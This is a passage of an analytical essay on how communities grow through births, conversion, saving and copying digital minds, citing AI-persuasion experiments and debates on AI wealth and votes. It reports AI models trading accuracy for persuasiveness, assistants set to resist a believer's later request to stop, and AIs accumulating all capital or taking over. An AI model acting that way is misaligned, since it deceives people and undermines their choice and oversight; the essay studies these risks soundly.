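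Not all of this growth came from conversion. Stark argued that Christians survived epidemics at higher rates than pagans because they responded differently, so some of his 40% per decade came from lower mortality. Even with that included, 3.4% a year is almost exactly the rate at which Haredim grow today, mostly by having children. The most famous case of growth by conversion was thus no faster than growth through births can be. It transformed the empire because it continued for three centuries while the population around it hardly grew.

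### Why strict groups keep their members

People may join a community for its company and mutual help but contribute little. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that demanding rules about dress, diet or leisure deter such free riders.

In a hypothetical congregation, each member's benefit equals the average number of hours that members give each week. Half give ten hours and half give two, so everyone gets a benefit of six. The congregation then adopts a rule that reduces each member's benefit by three. The less committed members are left with three, and they leave if life outside is worth four. Once they have all gone, the average rises to ten and the committed members have a net benefit of seven, up from six. If the rule makes members' clothes and diet awkward in outside company, those who stay will also spend more time with the congregation.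 Iannaccone adds that, past some point, strictness drives away committed people too.

In the contagion formula, strictness lowers both *b* and *m*, and it raises the community's long-run share only if *m* falls by the larger proportion. The growth of conservative churches in America fits retention better than conversion as an explanation, since they kept more of their members without winning more converts from mainline churches. The argument also implies that a strict community may not want an easy source of recruits, because a machine that persuaded thousands of half-convinced people to join would bring in the free riders that its rules are meant to keep out.

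### What the AI experiments found

Persuasive conversation used to require a person's time. Language models can now do it with little human effort, and several very large experiments have measured how well they persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

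Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Talking to GPT-4o shifted people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness usually made the claims less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest recruiter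 with as many claims to make as a dishonest one might therefore be just as persuasive.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people with a cash incentive to win. The AI beat ordinary survey workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Having the same AI coach the debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human message length and writing speed did. This suggests that most of its advantage came from how much it could say.

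Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. A community that wanted to change people's minds this way would therefore have to keep talking to them.

### From an opinion to a new member

Joining a community may mean new friends, a new diet and a different choice of whom to marry, so it is a much bigger step than agreeing more with a statement about policy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured something closer to joining. After talking to an AI, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced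 the most signatures. Facts changed opinions but were not especially effective at getting people to act. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not.

This suggests that AI will do more to turn sympathizers into participants, or to bring back lapsed members, than to convert strangers. Even that is uncertain, because signing a petition takes almost no effort. In the 1960s, Stark and John Lofland studied the first American followers of the Korean-based Unification Church and concluded that people joined when their ties to members came to outweigh their ties to outsiders. If most conversions work like that, a fourteen-minute argument does not affect their main cause.

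An AI could itself be the social tie through which someone converts. Beth Barnes's essay *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) compares the likely influence of AI companions to that of a charismatic, opinionated partner. She gave a 30% chance that such companions would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, but called her numbers very made-up.

AI could also break the link between a community's size and its recruiting power. In the contagion model, small communities grow slowly at first because they have few recruiters. With enough computing power, a small community could use AI to talk to everyone. If it persuaded just 0.2% of outsiders to join each year, and nobody left, it would grow from almost no members to about 18% of people after a century. A community that began with 1% and relied on its members to recruit, with *b* at 2%, would have about 7%. Wealth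 would then matter more to recruitment than membership. Attention would be harder to buy, since the researchers had to pay people to sit through these conversations, and rival recruiters would be competing for the same people's time.

### Assistants that keep people faithful

Communities may find it easier to use AI to keep members than to recruit them, since believers can ask for help keeping their beliefs. Barnes expects persuasive AI to make people hold on to ideologies longer and pass them on more faithfully, which would strengthen selection for the ideologies that spread most aggressively. She also expects people to shield themselves and their children from outside content because they fear manipulation by other people's AI. In the extreme case, society would split into closed groups that cannot cooperate.

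The earlier example of a community with six children per woman shows how much this could matter. Raising its retention from 85% to 99% increases its growth per generation only from 2.55 times to 2.97 times, but reduces outsiders' final share of the population from about 20% to less than 2%.

In the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, everyone receives a claim to a part of space. In a 2026 online discussion of the scenario, one reader objected that much of the universe would go to religious fundamentalists. Another replied that the rules could include a right of exit, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same creed for more than a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked what would prevent people from telling their AI assistants "keep me faithful to X" in order to show their loyalty.

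One commenter replied that few people would do this, because it takes an odd combination of religious orthodoxy and strategic thinking about advanced AI. The commenter also thought that even believers who could not change their creed would create much good over a billion years. Dai answered that nobody needs to be strategic, because once AI assistants can do this competently, someone among billions of believers will ask them to. In Dai's view, the practice will then spread by imitation and competitive signalling, as the doctrine of hell for unbelievers did.

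Dai's argument about how the practice would start is the more convincing one. Haredi rabbis already certify "kosher" phones that block most of the internet, and in some circles owning an ordinary phone counts against a family. An assistant with a faithfulness setting could work the same way. Once many members have switched it on, leaving it off looks like doubt, and the setting becomes one of Iannaccone's costly rules, which half-hearted members will refuse.

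The doubt about duration is harder to answer, because "faithful to X" needs interpreting, and rival believers' assistants could drift apart much as their churches have. But selection can work in far less than a billion years. If a creed held its members for a few centuries, a two-point growth advantage would have time to turn a tiny minority into a majority.

Commenters suggested two remedies. One was a global rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. The other was for AI to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which supporters of the idea call coherent extrapolated volition. In one commenter's short version, people would get a warning whenever they would certainly later wish they had been warned. Both remedies would need an authority that could overrule an assistant's instructions, and a strict community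 would probably see that authority as a rival trying to convert its members.

### When every side has an AI

In the equation of Abrams and colleagues, persuasion does not cancel out when every community has equally good recruiters. Better persuaders on both sides raise *c*, the readiness to switch, and leave *u* unchanged. If *c* doubles, the community that people find more useful wins in half the time. Communities with equal access to recruiters will also use them unequally, since missionary utopians will send them out and many other communities will not want to.

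Hackenburg and colleagues observe in their study of expert persuaders that the companies supplying the models could favour one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every user has the same access. Some bias already exists, whether or not anyone intended it. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked language models for advice about moving from one religion to another, and then about the reverse. The models consistently favoured some religions and subtly discouraged conversion to others. Religious groups are responding with AI of their own. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, a 2026 *Economist* article, describes companies that build "harnesses" to keep chatbots' answers within a faith's teaching.

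Individuals could have AI advisers to protect them. A reader of the AI 2040 scenario asked whether recruiters' AIs would then just try to persuade the advisers, and whether anyone knows that the defender would have the advantage. Nobody has tested this at scale, but the experiment with slowed-down AI hints that advisers could help. Limiting the AI's messages to human length and speed cut its effect by about 30%, and an adviser could impose that limit on any recruiter without judging who was right.

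But a strong defence would not protect variety. An adviser that turns away missionaries can also turn away critics and old friends who have left, so *b* and *m* would fall together. Hardly anyone would move between communities, and the communities with the most children would gain share, with almost no departures to slow their growth.

A free conversion requires more than the absence of force. Nozick's minimal state also forbids fraud, but deceptive persuasion is hard to police. In the tests against experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Skill at persuasion does not seem objectionable in itself, since someone whom an AI convinces with true and relevant facts has chosen as freely as someone who read them in a book. A method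 of persuasion is objectionable when it works equally well whether or not its claims are true. Human persuaders use such methods too, so a rule strict enough to annul these conversions would also annul many ordinary ones.

A believer who asks an assistant for help in staying faithful is also choosing freely, as long as the assistant will stop when asked. Telling it to ignore later requests to stop would in practice take away the believer's right to leave, even though the law still granted it. Children are a harder case because their parents would instruct the assistant. The children's class in Alexander's archipelago would now have to compete with an assistant that the child has known since infancy and that can answer every point the teacher makes.

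## Growth by saving and investment

A community can also gain influence without gaining members, by saving. Wealth pays for land, schools, missionaries and lobbyists, so a small, rich community may shape the future more than a large, poor one. Economists use the term *market selection* for the way saving and trade shift wealth, without force, towards people with certain habits and beliefs.

In the simplest case, two investors live entirely off their wealth and earn the same return *r*. The frugal one spends 1% of her wealth each year and the other spends 3%. Their fortunes grow at *r* − 1% and *r* − 3%, so hers grows two percentage points faster whatever the return is. If she starts with 1% of their combined wealth, the share formula implies that she has half after about 230 years, and her share then approaches one. By the time she has half, the other investor is about a hundred times richer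 than when he started if the return is 5%, but has only a tenth of his initial wealth if it is 2%.

### Risk and long-run growth

Real investments are risky, and the gamble with the highest average payoff can still ruin nearly everyone who takes it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In each round, an investor bets some fraction of his wealth on heads and wins or loses that amount.

| Fraction of wealth bet | Growth of average wealth per round | Growth that nearly everyone gets in the long run |
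|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

The columns differ because a few very lucky people pull up the average. Over many rounds, almost everyone wins close to 60% of the time. Someone who bets half his wealth each round therefore multiplies it by 1.5 in about six rounds out of ten and by 0.5 in the other four, which leaves him poorer. The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of these multipliers, so wealth grows fastest in the long run for an investor who maximizes its expected logarithm. This is the Kelly rule, which for this coin means betting 20% of one's wealth each round.

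The long-run outcome can take a long time to arrive. If a million people each repeatedly bet half their wealth on their own coin tosses, the luckiest few keep the group's total wealth growing at close to 10% a round for roughly the first hundred rounds. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors could dominate a market in this way. Lawrence Blume and David Easley reply in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that this requires an infinite supply of investors, and that in any finite group the luck runs out.

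In a real market, investors bet against one another, and prices set the odds. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) summarizes their 1992 results for this case. Suppose one investor saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else, and divides her savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. If nobody else does equally well, she eventually owns everything. A rational investor with different tastes for risk can lose everything to someone who follows a rule that no rational person would choose.

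### Patience and accurate beliefs

The 1992 result takes people's saving rules as given. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let people choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient people, those who predict most accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to people who differ in patience. They assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out in any event they care about. If total resources do not grow without limit, survival then depends only on beliefs and on each person's discount factor, the weight they give to next year's welfare relative to this year's. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because people's saving offsets any growth they lose through their choice of portfolio.

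When each year's events are independent of the last, the people who survive are those with the highest value of

ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The error is the average amount by which false beliefs slow the growth of a person's wealth. In a market where people bet on the 60% coin once a year, someone who thinks the coin is fair has an error of 0.020. If he spends 1% of his wealth a year, his discount factor is 0.99 and his score is −0.030. Someone who knows the true odds but spends 4% a year has a score of −0.041. The first person's score is higher, so he ends up with all the wealth, and the market's odds come to match his false belief.

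Incomplete markets make the outcome less predictable. Optimists may bid up the price of an asset until well-informed people reasonably decide to spend more now and save less, and the well-informed dwindle as a result. The economist Tarek Coury and his co-author showed that a range of beliefs, some false, survives in such markets however patient their holders are. Real markets are incomplete, so selection for accuracy is the weaker part of the theory. Tastes also matter in a growing economy. People whose desire for further consumption fades slowly have more reason to postpone spending, and Blume and Easley show that this can be enough to reverse the result.

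Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, connected saving with births. In their model, population rises to the most that the environment can sustain, and the preferences that remain are those that leave the most descendants within that limit. People with these preferences save the amount that allows the highest lasting consumption per person, which economists call the golden rule. They act as if they valued every future generation's welfare as much as their own. They save no more than this because extra capital would take more output to maintain than it adds. Hanson (1997) cited this paper in *Evolved Preferences*, a post to an online mailing list, when he asked whether our descendants will want what we want.

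In these models, selection mostly favours patience, a high saving rate and enough risk-taking for long-run growth. None of these traits requires a particular final goal. A monastery, a family firm, a fund for endangered frogs and a pure expander would gain wealth at the same rate if they saved and invested alike.

But some goals require spending now. A charity that wants to feed people who are hungry today must spend today, and a community that values festivals has to pay for them every year. Even a patient foundation's share of wealth shrinks once it starts spending on its purpose. The largest fortunes will therefore tend to belong to people who have not yet used them, and a pure expander never spends its fortune on anything except further growth.

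### Wealth after automation

Wages currently slow this kind of selection, because people who save little still earn. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI will change this. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, returns therefore fell and wages rose. But they expect that once machines can do all the work, adding machines will no longer raise the value of human labour, and nearly all income will go to the owners of machines.

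If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, shares of wealth would stay fixed, as Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes. Those shares would be very unequal, since the richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public stocks and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel expect shares to diverge instead, because the rich already save more and can invest in private companies closed to small investors. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

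Trammell and Patel conclude that the earth will go to those who start out richest, are most patient, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and are most able to commit themselves and their heirs to continuing. They think Kaufmann was wrong to expect the most fertile groups to inherit it.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, either people must have no advantage in any task or capital must keep growing without limit. Rapid progress makes such growth harder by making last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must yield more than 33% a year forever, however many there already are. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead level off at 70% or 80%.

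This is a good objection to the forecast about wages, but it does not stop selection among owners. Even if accumulation ends once the return falls to the lowest level that savers will accept, people may differ in patience. In that case, the return keeps falling until only the most patient still think saving worthwhile, while everyone else gradually spends what they have and lives on wages. Wealth also becomes concentrated in the simulated economy of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where capital still needs labour and growth settles down, because some people earn persistently higher returns than others.

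Another objection is that people will always want some things from other people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects this to keep human work valuable, and asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material needs are met. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) accepts that human work could stay valuable. If people tire of machine-made goods quickly enough, a mild taste for live concerts could eventually direct most spending to musicians. He thinks this probably won't happen, partly because some people will never run out of uses for capital. A utilitarian who could turn machines into happy artificial minds would always want more machines, and one such person who kept accumulating them could in principle drive labour's share of income to zero. Market selection makes this more likely, since someone who always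 wants more capital has little reason to stop reinvesting.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects to the assumption that people will still own the capital. He argues that if AIs can own property, the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them, and they will end up with everything. This would still be selection through wealth, with AIs as the fastest savers. He also doubts that AIs far more capable than people would respect human property rights, which would be a failure of the common rules.

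### Heirs, gifts, taxes and seizure

Heirs have often ended this kind of selection by spending what they inherit. A fortune that grows two percentage points a year faster than others becomes 1.8 times as large relative to them over thirty years, but heirs who squander 45% of it at each handover erase that gain. Their spending offsets the fortune's growth much as children leaving a sect offset the sect's growth.

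Trammell and Patel expect that after automation the rich will take more precautions against heirs spending the family fortune, because a family that spent its capital could never earn it back. Trusts can already stop heirs from spending quickly. An older device, the fee tail, kept land in a family by preventing the heir from selling it, but most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. A society that dislikes permanent fortunes can therefore refuse to enforce the arrangements that preserve them.

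Gifts slow the giver's growth too, but whether they slow the concentration of wealth depends on who receives them. Poor households mostly spend the money they are given, while a patient foundation keeps it invested and compounding. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel call this minimum nearly meaningless if returns are many times higher, but it would still reduce a foundation's share of wealth. The foundation would keep growing, but its assets would fall by about 5% a year relative to those of a trust that earned the same return and spent nothing.

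A tax at the same rate on everyone's wealth also has no effect on anyone's share of wealth, unless the government distributes the revenue more equally than it collects it. Suppose the frugal investors, with their two-point advantage, are 1% of people, and the tax doesn't change anyone's spending rate. If the government taxes all wealth at 1% a year and divides the revenue equally among everyone, the frugal investors' share levels off at about 51% of wealth. With a 2% tax, it levels off at 10%.

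People would probably respond, however. Albrecht points out that savers can avoid even a worldwide tax by saving less, which would leave fewer machines and lower wages. Investors can also avoid a local tax by putting new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that this would give the low-tax country twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade with a 5% return, or in a year with a 100% return. In a free-association framework where each community sets its own taxes, such moves would make it very hard for any one community to tax capital heavily.

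Governments also choose between spending now and spending later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, and find that the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future. An impatient public would take more now and leave less to grow, so selection could favor patience among governments as well as investors.

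Seizure is the crudest check on growth by saving. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries because their estates were not divided among heirs when members died. Henry VIII's government then took nearly all of this land in about five years. Even a small annual risk of seizure matters over centuries. With a 1% chance each year, a fortune has about a one in ten chance of lasting the 230 years that the frugal investor needed to reach half of all wealth.

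A free-association framework would remove some of these checks. It forbids one community to seize another's property, and Nozick's minimal state may not tax some people to enrich others. Under his rules, the main threat to a patient community's wealth would be its own heirs. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if governments permanently capped the gap between the highest and the median income, selection could instead favor the people with the most children. Each child would be sure of a reasonable share, so parents would no longer have to choose between having many children and leaving each of them well off.

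## Growth by copying digital minds

Births, conversions and savings all take years to change a community's size or wealth by much. A community whose members ran as software could grow as fast as it could pay for computers. Its members might be *uploads* (computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would) or AIs that someone designed. A copy of either would start as an adult with the original's skills, memories and values, and would cost only hardware and energy. Philosophers dispute whether such minds would be conscious, but the argument from unequal growth assumes only that they can work, own property or vote.

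### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that 1,000 copies of one mind double in number every month. After 23 months there are 1,000 × 2^23, or about 8.4 billion, roughly the number of people on Earth. If nobody else grows, doubling every month is a growth advantage of about 830 percentage points a year in the share formula. A lineage (an original mind with all its copies and descendants) that starts with 1% of all minds would then reach half in under seven months, compared with 230 years for a two-point advantage.

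Departures do little to slow growth this fast. Even if copies left at a rate of 50% a year, the lineage's long-run share would be about 94%.

Hardware limits growth more tightly. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects uploads to multiply only as fast as factories can build their computers and someone will pay for them. If factories could double the supply of computers only once a year, the 23 months would become 23 years. Once every computer is in use, one lineage can gain on another only by outbidding it for computers. Its growth advantage then shrinks to however much more it can earn and save, and even a small rate of departure matters again.

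Retention could be nearly complete, because a copy starts out agreeing with its original about everything. Copies would still drift apart as their experiences differed, and Hanson suspects that someone with a million copies would try harder to be different. But a lineage could resist drift in ways no sect can. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) mention letting earlier saved versions of a mind veto later changes to it. A harsher method is to delete copies that stray and start fresh ones.

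A free-association framework would have to forbid such deletions as a use of force. It would also need a stronger right to leave than people have now, since a community could restart a departed member from a file saved before she decided to leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would prohibit reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded.

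A mind and its copy can share values without wanting the same outcome. If the mind mainly wants a comfortable life for itself, the two may end up fighting over one house. Copies of someone who wants to save endangered frogs all want the same frogs saved. Copying is therefore more useful to people devoted to a cause than to selfish people, and most useful to missionaries.

### Hanson on wages and selection

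Hanson's account of how copying would change wages starts with a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her house, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. The copy could also borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

Suppose each copy of an uploaded lawyer needs $10,000 a year for running costs and loan repayments, that she would find life worthwhile with $5,000 more, and that contract lawyers earn $100,000. She will keep agreeing to be copied until competition among the copies pushes the wage down to $15,000. Lawyers who insist on $60,000 will lose their work, and most contract lawyers will be copies of her. The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to be copied, as long as those who agreed were too numerous to conspire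 to keep wages up.

If another equally capable lawyer would accept $1,000 above running costs, her copies displace the first lawyer's. Wages thus fall towards those costs, which include whatever rest a mind needs to stay productive. The most-copied minds are those of capable people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders speed up this selection because such people are the most likely to repay. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that the resulting wage may be too low to keep a human alive.

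The first uploads might also have a lasting advantage, since they would have the most experience and employers would already trust them. Hanson thinks copies of the first few dozen could fill almost every kind of job. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on the same scenario, most of the population consists of copies of a thousand people or fewer. Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand, as Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

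Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection will favour whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments. People who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground. More surprisingly, people who copy themselves without restraint because they like having copies also end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. They become more numerous for a while, but their copies earn too little to pay for further growth. Selection also favours people who don't mind if a short-lived copy ends, an attitude Hanson compares to shrugging off a party that one was too drunk to remember.

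He doesn't think this has to be bad for everyone else. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. Their descendants would be a "rich but marginalized lineage". An existential utopian could accept that outcome, provided the property rights it depends on survived.

Hanson assumed that brain scanning would arrive before human-level AI. Progress in language models has made that order unlikely. His argument about wages also applies to designed minds, but their makers could try to build a mind that enjoys hard work at low pay instead of searching for a person who does. Selection would then act largely on the makers, and favour the values of whoever could afford the most hardware. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to legal personality for AI partly for this reason. In *Legal personality for artefacts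 breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she warns that giving legal responsibility to anything quick to replicate would make it "just a vector of power for capital".

### Votes and income for each person

In Hanson's market, reckless copiers lose out because their copies don't earn enough. Guaranteeing every person a vote or an income changes this, because each new copy then adds a vote or an income even if it does no work.

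Suppose a government divides $40 trillion a year equally among eight billion people, so that each receives $5,000. One person starts with 1,000 digital copies, which double in number every month and cost $500 a year each to run. If every copy also receives the payment, everyone's share falls to about $2,400 after 23 months and about $530 after 26. Making copies to collect the payment remains worthwhile until it falls to about $500 a year, which would not feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that an equal basic income would fall towards the subsistence level of a digital mind. Giving more to those who would benefit more from the money would not help humans either, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

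Copying creates the same problem for voting. Bostrom and Shulman argue that when someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In one example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's draft paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), a wealthy "Robo-Elon" makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections.

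Copying digital minds threatens the framework of free communities itself. Nozick's minimal state pays no basic income, so nobody could exhaust its funds by making copies. But if a common government such as Alexander's UniGov elected its leaders and gave every copy a vote, a community of copies could win control of it peacefully and then rewrite the rules on leaving and on the use of force.

### Rules for dividing votes and income

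Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether people would accept it for themselves in the same situation. They imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely limit this, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, the constitution might make them share their votes with their duplicates.

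The simplest voting rule is one vote per lineage. A mind and its million copies would share a single vote and have to agree on how to use it. Taken literally, the rule would also give a grandmother and all her children and grandchildren one vote among them, so it would need an exception for children.

Dividing shares among copies has the same effect on the totals but lets copies disagree. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploads, one commenter proposed that anyone who makes a copy, "electronic or flesh", should split their voting power with it. The political balance would then shift only when somebody changed their mind. After ten doublings each copy would have 1/1,024 of a vote. Dividing income works less well, because a thousand copies need a thousand times as much electricity.

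A required endowment works better for income. If a copy costs $500 a year to run and investments return 5%, its maker would have to set aside $10,000, and the copy would never need public money. But this rule alone would let people buy votes, and a million would cost $10 billion. Schwitzgebel notes that people could save money by running copies slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, a copy might need only $100, and a million votes would cost $100 million.

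Delayed voting rights would prevent surprises just before an election, but they only postpone the growth in votes. Schwitzgebel considers a wait of seven years, as for many immigrants, and thinks copying could still cause chaos after a few elections. It is also unclear how to count seven years for a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. Giving each copy a fraction of a vote would also only delay the growth. If every copy had a tenth of a vote, a lineage that doubled monthly would make up the difference in just over three months.

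Requiring licences for copying limits the population directly, but only if licences are scarce. Schwitzgebel calculates that even with a limit of one copy per mind per year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade.

| Rule | Near-copies | Merged minds | Secret copies | Children raised to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per lineage | Share the vote if someone can trace their origin | Belong to two lineages | Add no votes | Get full votes through the exception for children |
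| Shares divided among copies | Same as exact copies, if traced | Shares add up | Add no votes | Get full votes unless births divide shares too |
| Endowment for each new mind | Pay the full amount | Free one endowment | Escape the charge | Vote once funded |
| Delayed voting rights | Wait like anyone else | Unclear which mind's age counts | May lie about their age | Vote after the wait |
| Licensed copying | Escape unless licences cover all new minds | Might free a licence | Escape the limit | Escape unless licences cover births |

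*How five rules handle four difficult cases.*

A rule that makes digital minds share a vote only if they closely resemble each other can be evaded with near-copies. A mind could give each of its copies a different favourite colour and taste in music but the same politics. Tracing which mind was copied from which is more reliable, though it requires good records.

If minds can merge, people could split before an election to gain extra votes and merge again afterwards. Dividing a mind's voting share among its copies removes this incentive, because the copies' shares still add up to one vote. Giving each lineage one share doesn't clearly settle what happens when minds from two lineages merge. The merged mind must either vote twice or lose a vote that one of its parts used to have.

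Secret copies create a dilemma for licensing because giving illegal copies full rights would give people a reason to make them, while giving them none would create an underclass. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of minds that come from illegal mass replication. A commenter in *Ideas wanted* would instead transfer the offender's property and rights to the illegal copy. Another commenter replied that if an offender made a hundred copies, each would get only a hundredth of what the offender had to live on. The penalty also wouldn't deter someone who cares about a cause and expects the copy to carry it on.

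Enforcing any limit on copying also requires someone to check privately owned computers. To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that examines a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place and then erases its memory of everything else. One online commenter feared that enforcement would still mean state control of all hardware and software.

Children raised to agree with their parents are the hardest case, because human parents already pass on their politics and nobody reduces their children's votes. Digital parents could do this faster and more precisely, and their offspring would be new minds rather than copies. A government could require the offspring to differ politically from their parents, but a commenter in *Ideas wanted* objected that it might as well abolish voting and set policy itself.

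Dividing shares at every birth would close this gap, since large families would no longer gain votes for their community. The serious drawback is that people would have less say the more siblings they had. If a couple with one vote each had six children who inherited their shares, each child would end up with a third of a vote, while another couple's only child would have two. A law could treat digital births differently because they are so much faster and cheaper, and Bostrom and Shulman think such different treatment may be justified even between minds of equal moral status. It is probably best to require an endowment for every new digital mind, whether or not it is a copy, and to divide its maker's vote with it.

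### Equal standing and the fear of being outvoted

Dividing votes still gives some people less than a full vote. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe an imaginary AI called Emma whose mind resembles an adult human's. Her society's rules bind her, but she can't vote, own property or express political views, which they discuss as a possible case of wrongful disenfranchisement. If Emma deserves a vote, a copy of her seems to deserve one too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. At the moment of copying, a copy and its original have exactly the same abilities and experience, so under this principle they have the same moral status.

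In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI would be a person if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life, even if it felt nothing. They don't think current systems qualify. They also reject simply extending human rights to such persons, because a system that copies and merges itself at will may not contain a definite number of persons. They ask whether humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions. That would resemble an archipelago of communities, but any common government would still need a way to count votes. If each community had one vote, communities could gain votes by splitting.

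Bryson would avoid the problem by denying legal personality to every artefact, because she argues that nobody can build one that is a human being's peer. Her position is hardest to defend for uploads, since a woman who voted last year would lose her vote when she moved to a computer, even if she thought and behaved exactly as before.

The people whom copies would outvote also have a serious complaint, because an election that anyone can win by buying enough copies no longer gives citizens an equal say. An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, distinguishes a single mind whose interests outweigh a human's from many minds whose combined interests do. Copying alone produces only the second case. No copy has a stronger claim than a human voter, so the voter's complaint is against the person who made so many copies.

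That is a good reason to take the copies' votes out of their maker's share. Unlike a child, a copy of an adult also remembers agreeing to the arrangement. But the agreement counts for less as copies build separate lives, and for very little if a maker designed the mind to agree. Bostrom and Shulman warn that copying one unusually compliant individual could create an enormous exploited underclass.

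Many other rights don't lose value as more minds hold them. Protecting one copy from torture or deletion doesn't weaken anyone else's protection, so copies can have this right in full even where they have only part of a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but cautions that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over.

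Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that a dozen American states have considered bills since 2022 to deny personhood to AI systems. Public opinion may end up more divided. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, and 30% would support further civil rights.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting humans, without reducing anyone's vote, by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the protections. Nozick rules out something similar when he forbids imagining people who are bound to want the world they are in. Shulman and Bostrom argue that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results. This is a reasonable defence of designing minds to respect others, but a weaker defence of designing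 a majority of the electorate, because whoever built that majority first could also decide which protections it would uphold.

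## Group selection among competing societies

Communities gain people or wealth gradually through births, conversions, savings and copying. They can also succeed or fail as a whole. A community may run out of money and break up, conquer its neighbours, or become so pleasant that many people want to join. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how well its members cooperate.

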